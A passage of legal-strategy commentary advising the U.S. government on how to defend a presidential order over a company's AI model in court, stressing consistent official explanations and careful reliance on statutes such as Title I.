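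These arguments can fail if officials give different explanations. Perlman disowned Baldridge's claim of unlimited power after about a week, but by then Pine had quoted the government's own memorandum against it. In February 2026, Trump and Hegseth announced more than their lawyers would defend. Before any order goes out, the White House, the Commerce Department and the Solicitor General should agree in writing on the source of the power and its limits, and nobody should announce anything broader.

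The lawyer who appears at the first hearing should keep every statutory argument that can honestly be made. That might mean relying on Title I for the supply of the model, and on the Constitution only until Congress has had time to act. If the judge asks whether the government disclaims any statute, the lawyer should name the ones it relies on and explain what each covers. If none covers possession of the company, the government should find that out before the president signs the order.
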